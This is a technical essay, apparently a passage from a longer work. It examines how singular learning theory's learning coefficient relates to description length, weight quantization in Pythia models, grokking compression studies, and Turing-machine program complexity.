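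The choice ε = a/n balances the two parts of the message. Suppose that λ = 10 and n is a million, and count only the codeword's leading term, λ log(n/a), and the extra length from rounding, which is up to about a nats. The total is 139 nats with a = 1 and 125 with a = 10. It rises to 192 at a = 100, because the net is so coarse that rounding makes the fit much worse. At a = 0.1 it is 161, because the sender specifies the hypothesis more finely than this amount of data warrants. In this rough calculation, the total is smallest when a = λ.

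Compared with a tolerance of 1/n, a tolerance that shrinks faster lengthens the codeword by an amount that grows without limit. It doesn't improve the data part, because p̂ is already a distance of order 1/n from the truth. If the tolerance is g(n)/n, where g(n) grows without limit, rounding can lengthen the data part by an amount that grows like g(n), while the codeword shortens by only about λ log g(n).

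### From the net point to the truth

The codeword's length depends on the volume around p*, but λ describes the volume around q, and the two volumes can shrink at different rates. In the model with a = w³, the volume around slope 0 shrinks like ε^(1/6), because G = w⁶ there, while the volume around any other slope shrinks like ε^(1/2). If the true slope is 0 and the sender rounds to 2⁻⁹, it might seem that the exponent 1/2 must determine the codeword's length.

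It would if that net point stayed fixed while ε went to zero. But in the code, p* gets closer to q as ε shrinks, so the two are never clearly distinguishable at scale ε. The proof makes this precise by showing that a region around p* lies between two regions around q. If D(q‖p*) ≤ ε, there are constants C and C′ such that every parameter with D(q‖p_w) ≤ ε also has D(p_w‖p*) ≤ Cε, and every parameter with D(p_w‖p*) ≤ Cε also has D(q‖p_w) ≤ C′ε.

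By the volume law, multiplying the tolerance by C multiplies the volume around q by about C^λ. This changes the codeword's length by λ log C, which does not depend on n. The length of the codeword for p* therefore differs by a bounded amount from that of a codeword based on the volume around q at tolerance 1/n, which is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. The data part also adds only a bounded amount, so the theorem follows.

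*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that two-part codes are generally longer than the best codes that do not state a hypothesis. Here the extra length is bounded, provided that the precision of the stated hypothesis follows the volume of the good region. Under the theorem's conditions, then, the λ log n term in the free energy is the code length needed to state a hypothesis.

### Simplicity as parameter volume

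A hypothesis has a short codeword if much of the parameter space produces it. In the cubic model, slope 0 takes only 3.3 bits because about a tenth of all values of w give a slope within 2⁻¹⁰ of zero. The codeword for the function that always predicts zero ranges from 3.3 to 10 bits across the three architectures. How simple a function is therefore depends on the architecture and the range of weights.

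Changing the parameterization of the slope from a = w to a = w³ lowers the coefficient of log n from 1/2 to 1/6, so the gap between the two codeword lengths for slope 0 grows with the amount of data. At ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the codeword takes 20 bits with a = w and 6.7 bits with a = w³. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, changes by at most a constant when the programming language changes.

A regular model allows a simpler code. The sender can lay a rectangular grid over the parameters, with a spacing of order 1/√n in each of the d directions, and give every grid point a codeword of the same length. Each codeword then takes (d/2) log n nats to leading order, whatever the true distribution is. With two weights and a spacing of 2⁻⁹, a grid has about a million points, so a codeword takes 20 bits. If the model uses only the product w₁w₂, many of those bits only distinguish between pairs of weights that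 give practically the same slope. The volume code pools such pairs and needs 7.0 bits for slope 0.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that removes the influence of the architecture. It weights each parameter by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which gives equal weight to equally distinguishable distributions. In the example, all slopes are equally easy to distinguish from their neighbours, so each of the thousand net points gets ten bits. For the cubic model, Jeffreys' weight is proportional to w², which is small where many weights give nearly the same slope, so slope 0 loses its advantage. For the product w₁w₂, the determinant is zero everywhere, so one must define the prior on slopes instead of weights.

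Rissanen's lower bound on redundancy for the slopes, ½ log n, allows exceptions only on a set of slopes with zero length. The cubic model beats the bound at a single slope. Anyone could do the same for slope 0.3 by giving it a short codeword in advance. Whether the volume code is a good code therefore depends on whether real data tend to come from the functions that fill much of the parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues show how long the codewords are, which does not settle this question.

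### What the assumptions cost

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible observations. The paper describes this as a severe restriction, adopted for ease of exposition, with no fundamental obstacle to removing it. Digital images and texts of bounded length already satisfy the assumption.

The lower bound η on all probabilities is a more restrictive assumption. It excludes deterministic programs, which give probability zero to every output but one. A network that ends in a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, satisfies the condition if its weights are bounded, but η may be tiny. The constant C in the comparison of volumes is of order 1/η, so the proof allows the codeword to be longer than λ log n by about λ log(1/η). This excess is larger than λ log n until n exceeds 1/η. Because probabilities sum to one, 1/η is at least the number of possible observations.

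The resulting guarantee is vacuous for language models. The theorem requires independent observations, but successive words are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest splitting text into chunks the length of the model's context window and treating each chunk as one observation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and chunks of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^9,600 possible observations, more than any corpus will ever contain. The true constant may be far smaller than the bound used in the proof, but nobody has shown that it is.

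The paper describes the need for independent data as a severe weakness for applications to language. Treating chunks of text as independent is reasonable for how pretraining feeds them to a network, but it does not cover how a model continues a long prompt or what it gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Related theory includes extensions to dependent data, but they usually require the source to have stable long-run statistics, which natural language probably lacks.

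The model must also contain the true distribution, which no network trained on real text does. When the true distribution lies outside the model, the excess loss is a difference between two divergences. This difference need not behave like a squared distance, so the volume comparison can fail.

Another limitation is that the theorem's λ is the global coefficient, because V_q(ε) includes every parameter in W that gives nearly the right distribution, however far it is from the trained weights. If training stopped at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1/2 in the earlier example G = w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC there would be 1/2, but the theorem's codeword for the function would grow only as ¼ log n, because the more degenerate origin gives the same function. To obtain the LLC, one must restrict W to a neighbourhood of the trained weights, as with the mixture code. Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument to connect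 the LLC to the precision of a network's stored weights.

The stated codeword lengths obey Kraft's inequality only approximately, because the regions around neighbouring net points can overlap and their shares of the parameter space may add up to more than one. Assigning each parameter to its nearest net point fixes this by dividing the space into cells whose shares add up to exactly one. If the net points are well spaced, each cell contains a smaller region of the original kind, so the fix adds only a constant to the codeword lengths.

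### A partition that gets finer with the data

Troiani and Murfet describe the two-part code as the core inspiration for their own construction, which uses an exact partition from the start. Their program reads random bits and writes data, starting with the whole parameter space as one cell. Before writing observation t, it repeatedly halves the sides of its current cell and picks one of the resulting cells at random, in proportion to their prior probability. It stops halving once moving within the cell changes the log-probability of any single observation by at most 1/t². Then it draws an observation from the distribution at the cell's centre.

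Over the whole run, these errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯ = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats. For every n and every data set, the probability that the program writes that data set is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of its probability under the Bayesian mixture. The program does not need n as an input, whereas the two parties who share a net must know it.

This program, however, yields a mixture rather than a two-part code. In Troiani and Murfet's example with two parameters, a cell has sides of 2⁻³⁹ by the millionth observation, so naming one would take 78 bits, which is far more precision than a million observations justify. The program can use such small cells because the probability of the data is a sum over all cells, so nobody has to name the one that the program picked.

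Since the program is one of those that the Solomonoff prior M sums over, the authors obtain

−log M(X^n) ≤ n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where X^n stands for the n observations. They assume a computable model and Watanabe's conditions, so the truth need not lie in the model. But this is only an upper bound. If some optimal parameter w₀ is itself computable, a program that calculates it and encodes the data accordingly costs only a constant beyond n L_n(w₀), and for large n this is less than λ log n.

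The two results partly answer Murfet's warning. A version of MDL now exists that does not require an invertible Fisher matrix, and λ appears in it as he had expected. The conditions still exclude most trained networks. The description length measures parameter volume rather than the simple count of parameters or program symbols that he had warned against presuming.

### An earlier criterion from the Fisher matrix

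Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, had already tried to give deep networks an MDL criterion. They began with the classical formula for the description length under Jeffreys' prior:

n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(w) dw.

I(w) is the Fisher matrix, and the integral measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. For neural networks, this formula has the same faults as the BIC. Its parameter count favours shallow networks over deep ones, although deep ones generalize well.

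Sun and Nielsen replace the parameter count with a local dimensionality, the rank of the Fisher matrix at a given parameter. They use the matrix to measure lengths in parameter space and allow some directions to have length zero, meaning that the network's predictions do not change to first order along them. Such directions arise, for example, when a neuron gives the same output for every input or when two neurons in a layer duplicate each other. The rank calculated on n training examples is at most n(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. A network trained to sort a million images into ten classes therefore has a local dimensionality of at most nine million, however many weights it has.

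The code length comes from expanding the loss to second order around the best fit and averaging over a Gaussian prior. If the prior has variance σ² in some direction, the loss has curvature h there, and the best fit lies near the centre of the prior, that direction adds about ½ log(1 + nσ²h) nats. With n = 10⁶ observations and σ² = 1, this is 6.9 nats for h = 1, 0.35 nats for h = 10⁻⁶ and nothing for h = 0. The paper describes flat directions as contributing "negative complexity", because their curvature terms offset the penalty for the number of parameters. This name overstates the effect, since the paper also proves that the total complexity is never negative. A flat direction adds nothing to the code length, but it does not shorten the code for the rest of the model.

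For an unused weight, this criterion agrees with the learning coefficient. They differ when the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. At w = 0 in the cubic model, the excess loss is w⁶ and the curvature is zero, so the criterion adds nothing, whereas the correct leading term is (1/6) log n, or 2.3 nats for a million observations. In general, if the matrix of second derivatives of G has rank r at a minimum in a model with d parameters, the LLC can lie anywhere from r/2 to r/2 + (d−r)/4. For 100 million weights and a rank of nine million, this range runs from 4.5 million to about 27 million. In the December 2023 version of their paper, which was published in a journal in 2025, Sun and Nielsen suggest that higher-order terms could make the criterion more practical, but they do not work them out.

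They also criticize their own Gaussian prior because it counts equivalent networks more than once. The version they derive from Jeffreys' prior avoids this by integrating only over directions that change the predictions. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately count every equivalent parameter setting in their volume code, which makes some of its codewords short.

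## From coding the data to coding the weights

A short code for data does not by itself give a small file of weights. In a practical version of the sequential code, the sender and the receiver train identical copies of a network on the observations already sent and use the current copy to encode the next observation. When the transmission ends, both have the trained network at full precision, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The receiver can compute the weights only because it now has the training data, so someone who wants the network without the data still needs a file of weights.

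*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks compress their training data even when the total includes the bits that encode the parameters. This gives only a loose upper bound on the parameters' encoded length, which could be almost as large as the number of bits the network saves on the data.

The two-part code specifies a hypothesis, so its codeword could in principle serve as the file. With λ = 1,000 and a million observations, the leading term is about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. But to turn the codeword back into weights, the receiver must construct the whole net and compute the parameter volume around each of its points. This is easy for a thousand slopes, but a network whose behaviour can vary in 1,000 independent ways, with a thousand distinguishable settings of each, needs a net of 10^3,000 points. Practical formats store each weight in a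 fixed number of bits, and a computer can read them without using the loss. There are two arguments for a connection between λ and the number of bits needed to specify the weights themselves.

### Refining a parameter

Murfet has sketched the first argument informally. Suppose that we already have a parameter s whose excess loss is below ε, and we want one whose excess loss is below a much smaller tolerance η. (In this section η is a loss tolerance, not the lower bound on probabilities in the previous one.) We get there by halving the tolerance again and again. Each halving takes about λ bits if we ignore the multiplicity, and there are log₂(ε/η) halvings, so the refined parameter w satisfies roughly

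K(w | s) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η),

where K(w | s) is the length of the shortest program that prints w when it receives s as input. With λ = 100 and twenty halvings, the refinement costs 2,000 bits. Murfet takes the final tolerance from the computer's floating-point precision, which limits the number of halvings.

To carry out a single step, the sender and receiver use shared random numbers to draw the same sequence of points uniformly from the current region. By the volume law, about one point in 2^λ lands in the region for half the tolerance. The sender transmits the position of the first such point in the sequence, which takes about λ bits. This is impractical for large λ, since λ = 100 would require about 2¹⁰⁰ draws, but the argument concerns only the length of the message.

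Murfet leaves out the bits needed to specify s, which can far outnumber those needed to refine it. Suppose a network has a million weights between −1 and 1, and the low-loss region at the starting tolerance is a cube extending 0.1 to either side of the trained weights. The cube fills a fraction 10^(−1,000,000) of the parameter space, so locating it takes 3.3 million bits. With λ = 1,000, halving the tolerance twenty more times takes only 20,000 bits. Like the volume law it comes from, the argument therefore gives the rate at which the description length grows as the tolerance shrinks, but not the total length.

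It also assumes that the receiver can draw points from the low-loss region. The loss depends on the data distribution, so the receiver must have the loss function as well as s. But a receiver with the loss function needs only a short program that searches finer and finer grids of parameters and prints the first one whose loss is below a stated value. The program may run for an astronomically long time, but its length does not depend on λ. Murfet's inequality still holds for such a receiver, but only as a very loose upper bound.

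A receiver without the data can use s instead. The receiver knows the architecture, so it can calculate how far the predictions of any other parameter diverge from those of s. Under the conditions of the two-part theorem, the parameters whose divergence from s is within a few times ε include the whole low-loss region around the truth, and their volume is at most a constant times that region's. The two parties can draw points from this larger set until one has an excess loss below η. The sender's message then takes λ log₂(ε/η) bits plus a constant. Going from ε to η in one jump avoids adding the constant again at each intermediate step. This version requires the model to contain the true distribution. If the model predicts labels from images, the receiver must also know the distribution of images.

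### Rounding every weight

The second argument, by Urdshals and colleagues, is about ordinary rounding. A computer stores weights on a grid with some spacing h, and each grid point represents a small cell of the d-dimensional parameter space with a volume proportional to h^d. If the whole cell around the trained weights w* lies inside the low-loss region, then rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. The authors replace this condition by a weaker one, that the cell's volume be no larger than the region's. Dropping the constant c from the volume law, they obtain

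h^d ≤ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ and m are the local values at w*. The number of grid intervals per weight grows like 1/h, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per weight. At the coarsest spacing allowed, this number is

b* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Multiplying by d gives λ log₂(1/ε) bits for the whole network, the same rate as in the refinement argument.

A cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region without fitting inside it. For example, when G = w₁², the second weight has no effect, and at ε = 2⁻²⁰ the low-loss region is a strip 2 long and 2⁻⁹ wide. A square of equal area has sides of 1/16, so the formula gives 32 intervals, or five bits, per weight. But if such a square is centred on the line of perfect settings, w₁ = 0, two of its edges are 1/32 from the line, where the excess loss is 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousand times the tolerance. A square cell needs sides of 2⁻⁹ to fit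 inside the strip, which takes ten bits per weight. The network therefore needs 20 bits rather than the ten given by the formula, because the uniform grid uses half of them on w₂. A format with ten bits for w₁ and none for w₂ would need only ten in total.

In general, if the loss rises quadratically along even one direction, a cubic cell fits only if h shrinks like √ε, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight whatever λ is. The volume condition gives the correct rate when the loss rises equally fast in every direction, as in the bowl, but singular learning theory isn't needed for those cases.

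Containment is sufficient for a small loss but not necessary, since only the rounded point has to lie in the region. If we shift a grid at random, the average number of grid points in the region is the region's volume divided by h^d, so the condition of Urdshals and colleagues means that a randomly placed grid has on average at least one good point, meaning one inside the region. This average is misleading in the strip. With a spacing of 1/16, one grid in 32 has a whole column of 32 good points, and the other 31 have none. Even when good points exist, finding them takes a search, whereas standard rounding takes the grid point nearest to w*.

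Rescaling the weights shows the difference most plainly. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. If a hidden unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, we can multiply the unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing what the network computes. The LLC stays the same, but the outgoing weights now need a grid a thousand times finer. If the grid is uniform, every weight in the network then needs about ten more bits.

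The dropped constant is another problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of weights. For example, suppose the bowl G = Σ(wᵢ − aᵢ)² has a million weights and its lowest point has arbitrary coordinates aᵢ between −1 and 1. Rounding each weight to a spacing h produces a mean squared error of h²/12 per weight, so G stays near 0.5 if h is about 0.0024, which takes 9.7 bits per weight. The formula's leading term at ε = 0.5 is only half a bit per weight. It correctly adds half a bit per weight for each further halving of the tolerance, but it omits the other 9.2 bits.

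### Estimating the coefficient by random motion

To compare either argument with a real network, one needs a value for the LLC. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers estimate it with the formula

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over sampled weights − L_n(w*)),

where the samples come from the flattened posterior described earlier, with an added penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² that acts like a spring and keeps them near w*. If small disturbances of the weights hardly raise the loss, the estimate is low.

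The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the program moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues estimate the average loss from the batch losses that the program already calculates. Urdshals and colleagues report that each estimate for their largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, took about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor. They used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, with four chains of 100 or 200 steps, γ = 300 and nβ = 30.

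They also list serious doubts about the results. The known convergence theorems for SGLD require conditions, such as long chains with shrinking steps, that do not hold for all neural networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* likewise finds no guarantee of convergence and adds that tuning the sampler can take a lot of effort if the true coefficient is unknown. It gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables, whereas a neural network can have billions of weights.

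The estimate depends on β in practice, though in theory it should not. Only β = 1/log n has a theoretical justification, and Urdshals and colleagues found it too small for stable estimates. They cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that changing the temperature 1/β changes the scale at which the estimate probes the loss landscape. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses nβ = 2 and γ = 5 for a small network that learns modular addition, after a search for settings at which the estimate does not change with β. Its nβ is 15 times smaller, and its γ 60 times smaller, than the values for Pythia, the family of language models that Urdshals and colleagues studied.

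The estimates for Pythia are "on the order of hundreds", for networks with millions to billions of parameters, and the paper lists this among the problems as unrealistic. By the formula for λ̂, with nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 nats above that of w*. If this is the loss per token, which is how the paper defines L_n, the models with these weights are badly damaged, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The volume law describes the opposite limit, in which the excess loss goes to zero. If a whole chunk of 2,048 tokens counts as a single observation instead, the same 3.3 nats amount to 0.0016 nats per token. The absolute size of the LLC estimate therefore depends on conventions as well as on the sampler.

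At large scale, estimates can be checked against known values only for deep linear networks. For other networks, Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates within one model, using the same settings throughout training, and assume that any bias from those settings does not distort the comparison.

### The Pythia experiments

All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, from a large collection called the Pile, and snapshots of their weights (checkpoints) are public. Urdshals and colleagues used nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

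Their main test is quantization, which stores weights using fewer possible values. The quantizer takes a cut-off A and an even number N. It clamps every weight to the range from −A to A, then rounds it to the nearest of N − 1 evenly spaced values, one of which is zero. With N = 16, these values are 0, ±A/7, ±2A/7, …, ±A. For each N, they search for the A that gives the quantized model the lowest loss. A small A clamps the largest weights but leaves finer steps for the rest.

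The loss rises more as N gets smaller. The curves have a knee at an increase of about 0.5 nats, so the authors chose ε = 0.5 and called the smallest N that keeps the increase within ε the critical N. This tolerance is generous, because at that limit the quantized model gives the correct next token about 39 percent less probability, in the geometric mean. Other tolerances produced curves of similar shape.

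For each model, the critical N rose with the estimated LLC, and the relationship was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints. The linear fits have an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.98, but they leave out some checkpoints, which the plots show as transparent points. A fit to a stretch that looks straight will have a high R², so this figure describes only the fitted stretches of training. Two other checkpoints are missing from the plots because the quantization algorithm failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 and 70 million parameters.

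With a cruder quantizer, which sets A to the largest weight in the model, the critical N also rose with the LLC, but the linear fits were worse. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the optimized quantizer may probe the loss landscape closer to w*.

They also tested factorization, pruning and two ways of adding noise:

| Method | How it works | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Replaces weight matrices in selected layers by products of smaller ones | The share of parameters needed mostly rises with the LLC; it levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
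| Relative noise | Adds Gaussian noise in proportion to each weight | The tolerable noise mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Absolute noise | Adds Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight | No simple pattern |
| Pruning | Switches off randomly chosen attention heads, then retrains for 1,000 steps | Not compared, because the loss curves were too ragged |

Factorization is hard to judge in the small models because their input and output embeddings hold most of the parameters and were not factorized. The share of remaining parameters therefore stays close to one. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the paper notes that the knee late in training lies at a loss increase of 1 to 1.5, well above the tolerance of 0.5, which might explain the levelling off.

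The failure with absolute noise matters more for the theory. The volume argument and the spring in the LLC estimator both use distances in a fixed parameter space, so adding equal noise to every weight seems the most direct test. Urdshals and colleagues think the changing size of the weights during training probably affects the result. If so, it may also affect the quantization result. If the weights spread out during training while the loss tolerates the same absolute rounding error, the quantizer must cover a wider range with steps of the same size, so the critical N goes up even if λ has not changed.

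### Bits predicted and bits measured

At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the leading term of the formula is λ/d bits per weight. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general bound λ ≤ d/2, so this term is at most half a bit per weight.

The quantizer cannot produce a result that low. N = 2 would leave only the value zero and no finite step size, so the smallest usable N is 4, which allows the values −A, 0 and A. The paper's formula of log₂ N bits makes this two bits per weight, although three values need only about 1.6. Every bit width the experiment can record is therefore at least four times the largest possible value of the leading term.

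The gap is far wider with the estimated coefficients. For λ = 300, the leading term is 300 bits for the whole model, less than 40 bytes, whereas 6.9 billion weights at two bits each take up 1.7 gigabytes. Better estimates of λ could not close this gap, because even λ = d/2 gives too few bits. Nearly all the stored bits come from the constant that the formula drops and from the inefficiency of a uniform grid.

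Under the formula, changes of a few hundred in the estimate of λ are too small to account for any visible change in N. At ε = 0.5, the bit width changes by 1/d bits per unit of λ. Increasing N from 8 to 10 adds 0.32 bits per weight, so with 6.9 billion weights, λ would have to rise by 2.2 billion.

The axes of the plots do not match the formula either. Under the formula, log₂ N grows linearly with λ, so N should grow exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues plot and fit N, yet they describe the straight line as expected from the formula and discuss compressibility in bits in their introduction. The two laws are hard to distinguish over a short range. A straight line fits an exact exponential, sampled at evenly spaced values of λ, with an R² of 0.99 if N doubles over the range and 0.97 if it quadruples. An R² of 0.98 therefore does not confirm a linear law for N, nor does it refute a linear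 law for log₂ N unless N changes a great deal.

Training time also makes the correlation hard to interpret, because in most of the models both the estimated LLC and the critical N rise smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint. Urdshals and colleagues therefore expected, and report, that plotting N against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training, such as the number of tokens seen, might fit equally well. The correlation does rule out an estimator that returns mostly noise, or one whose values fall as the models become harder to compress. The result is therefore useful as an independent check on LLC estimation, which is how Urdshals and colleagues present it, but it does not show that λ determines the size of a compressed model.

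A better test would compare networks with the same training time and loss but different LLCs. Another would hold the network fixed and vary the tolerance ε, so that the unknown constant cancels. The formula then predicts λ/d extra bits per weight each time ε is halved, whereas a cell that must fit inside the region needs an extra half bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues tried several tolerances but used them to show that the curves keep their shape.

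### Networks that become simpler while they train

Training time always increases, so it cannot explain a complexity that rises and then falls, as happens in grokking. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked the compressed size of small transformers through this process in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). Their networks learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20 or 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

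When the weights were compressed directly, the file size hardly changed, because most of the information in the weights is noise from random initialization and training, and noise doesn't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed detail first. They replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones where this saved space, rounded the numbers, and passed the result to bzip2, a standard compression program. They searched automatically for the degree of simplification and rounding that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a tolerance ε, which was 1 in the main experiments. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression.

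In networks trained with suitable regularization, which penalizes complicated weights, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large. The pattern persisted when the authors changed the tolerance. Part of it may be due to their choice of regularizer, which favours matrices that smaller ones can approximate well, because their compressor relies on the same property.

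The compression method also mattered. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. The Pythia experiments use rounding alone for their main result, so they could miss this kind of simplification.

DeMoss and colleagues also varied the tolerance ε for the finished networks, which is the experiment that would test the refinement argument. They fitted curves of the form a log ε + b to the file size. If their compressor were as efficient as a code that follows parameter volume, the file would grow by λ bits each time ε halves, and the slope would give an estimate of λ that does not depend on b. For a compressor that rounds all the stored numbers equally, the slope may instead reflect how many numbers the file contains, with each number adding about half a bit per halving.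 The two readings predict different slopes for a degenerate network, but the study did not measure the LLC, so its results cannot show which is right.

Few studies seem to measure both quantities on the same network. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), which studies the same four operations modulo 97, treats singular learning theory and compression-based substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity as separate lines of earlier work. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the LLC during a grokking run on addition modulo 53, but does so to study superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

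*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) cites 2023 evidence from Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob that the LLC of networks that have learned modular arithmetic grows in proportion to the modulus p. A full table of answers has p² entries, so one might expect linear growth from a network that stores something for each number but not for each pair. A program for addition modulo p needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ p bits to state p. Doubling p therefore adds about one bit to the program but doubles the network's LLC.

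## Programs placed in a continuous space of noisy codes

The weights of a network trained on modular addition are not a program in any standard language, so it is unclear which program length their LLC should match. The LLC and program length can be compared more directly in a parameter space that contains the programs themselves. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) build such a space from Turing machines.

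A Turing machine has a finite set Q of states and a tape whose squares each hold one symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. Its program is a table of rules, one for each pair of state and symbol under the head. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and a move (left, right or stay). A universal machine reads such a table from a description tape and runs it on a separate work tape. In the paper, the input x is a string on the work tape, the simulation runs for a fixed number t of steps, and the output y is the state the simulated machine ends in, such as accept or reject.

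### Replacing symbols by distributions

In a noisy code, each entry on the description tape is a probability distribution over the values that the entry could have. Each time the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a new value from that distribution. A noisy code w therefore turns an input x into a distribution p(y|x,w) over final states, and these probabilities are polynomials in the coordinates of w. Ordinary programs are the corners of the space of noisy codes, where every entry has one value with probability one.

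Each rule has |Σ|−1 free probabilities for the symbol, |Q|−1 for the state and 2 for the move, for a total of |Σ|+|Q|. There are |Σ||Q| rules, so the space has |Σ||Q|(|Σ|+|Q|) dimensions. That is 30 dimensions for three symbols and two states, and 240 for four symbols and six states.

Fresh draws can produce behaviour that no single program has. *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics* (Waring, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Murfet, gives the example of a machine that starts on a counter. The machine writes 1 and moves right if the counter is 2, and writes 0 and stays if it is 0. Suppose the counter is 2 with probability h and 0 otherwise. The written symbol and the move depend on separate draws, so the machine writes 0 and moves right with probability h(1−h). If one draw fixed the counter for the whole run, the result would be an average over ordinary runs, and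 one would have to simulate each separately. Waring notes that with fresh draws one can evaluate the loss in polynomial time.

A synthesis problem consists of a distribution over inputs x and a correct output y for each input. The excess loss G(w) is the average of −log p(y|x,w) over this distribution. It is zero at every program that ends in the correct state on every input that can occur. It is usually also zero at many noisy codes that are not programs.

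### What one symbol costs

Suppose first that every entry is a bit, and let δᵢ be the probability of misreading bit i. If a correct program never uses bit i, δᵢ can take any value without changing the output, provided the machine reads the other bits correctly. This is a flat direction, like the unused weight in the strip, and it adds nothing to λ.

Suppose that the program consults s bits and draws each at most r times. The output can be wrong only if some draw is wrong, so the probability of a wrong output is at most r(δ₁ + ⋯ + δ_s). If G grows no faster than the square of this probability, then G stays below ε whenever each δᵢ is below some constant times √ε. Such codes fill a share of the space of order ε^(s/2), so λ ≤ s/2. Each bit used therefore adds at most 1/2 to λ. An entry with k possible values can go wrong in k−1 ways and adds at most (k−1)/2, and a whole rule adds at most (|Σ|+|Q|)/2.

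The assumption about the square fails in the original model. If the output is wrong with probability e, the excess loss is −log(1−e), which is about e for small e. The good region for a bit that the program uses once then has a width of about ε instead of √ε, so the bit contributes 1 to the local learning coefficient.

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, avoid this by mixing a small fraction μ of a fair coin toss into both the true output distribution and the model's. When e is far below μ, the excess loss is about e²/μ, so a used bit again contributes 1/2 to the local learning coefficient. When e is far above μ, the excess loss is about e. With n observations, the excess losses that matter are about 1/n, so the contribution of 1/2 appears only when n is well above 1/μ. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be so small that nobody would notice it in an experiment.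 In such an experiment, a used bit would behave as if it contributed 1.

### The bound by program length

Theorem 4.1 of the 2021 paper concerns a synthesis problem with a single correct output for each input, a uniform prior over noisy codes, and inputs written in a restricted alphabet. At least one machine with symbols in Σ and states in Q must solve the problem. For each machine that does, multiply the number of states it uses by the number of symbols it uses, counting every input symbol as used. Let c(q) be the smallest such product, where q stands for the problem. Then

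λ ≤ ½ (|Σ| + |Q|) c(q).

The proof starts with a machine that attains the minimum and fixes its rules for the states and symbols it uses. The entries of all other rules can vary freely without affecting the output. The resulting flat set of solutions has (|Σ|+|Q|) c(q) fewer dimensions than the whole space, and a theorem of Watanabe's shows that λ is at most half this difference.

Watanabe's theorem does not apply at a corner where the loss rises linearly, so the factor ½ needs the smoothing that Murfet and Troiani added later. For example, a machine with 12 states and four tape symbols runs for one step on each of three one-letter strings and must remain in its starting state. Each letter has 11 wrong next states, and without smoothing each of the 33 error probabilities adds linearly to the loss, so λ = 33. A machine with one state and at most four symbols can do the same task, so the bound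 with the factor ½ would be at most 32, which is less than λ. With smoothing, λ is 16.5. Without smoothing, the same proof gives a bound twice as large, which holds.

Clift and colleagues call c(q) the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem. They argue that c(q) agrees with the usual K up to a constant factor if the problem is to print a fixed string and t is large enough. But Σ and Q are fixed in advance, so longer programs eventually need a larger space, and then the factor |Σ|+|Q| grows too. For example, a machine with 100 states and two symbols has 200 rules. In binary, each rule takes ten bits (one for the symbol, seven for the state and two for the move), so the program is 2,000 bits long. The theorem's bound is 10,200, because each next-state entry has 99 possible wrong values. If the description tape held the bits one by one, each bit would add at most 1/2, giving a bound of 1,000.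 Murfet and Troiani see no theoretical obstacle to using a universal machine of this kind, but Waring considers the behaviour of its noisy version unclear.

The same argument works at every correct program, not only the shortest. It bounds the LLC at that program by (|Σ|+|Q|)/2 times the number of rules for the states and symbols the program uses. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient, so each of these bounds also applies to λ, and the shortest correct program gives the tightest. In this sense, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function bounds its λ from above.

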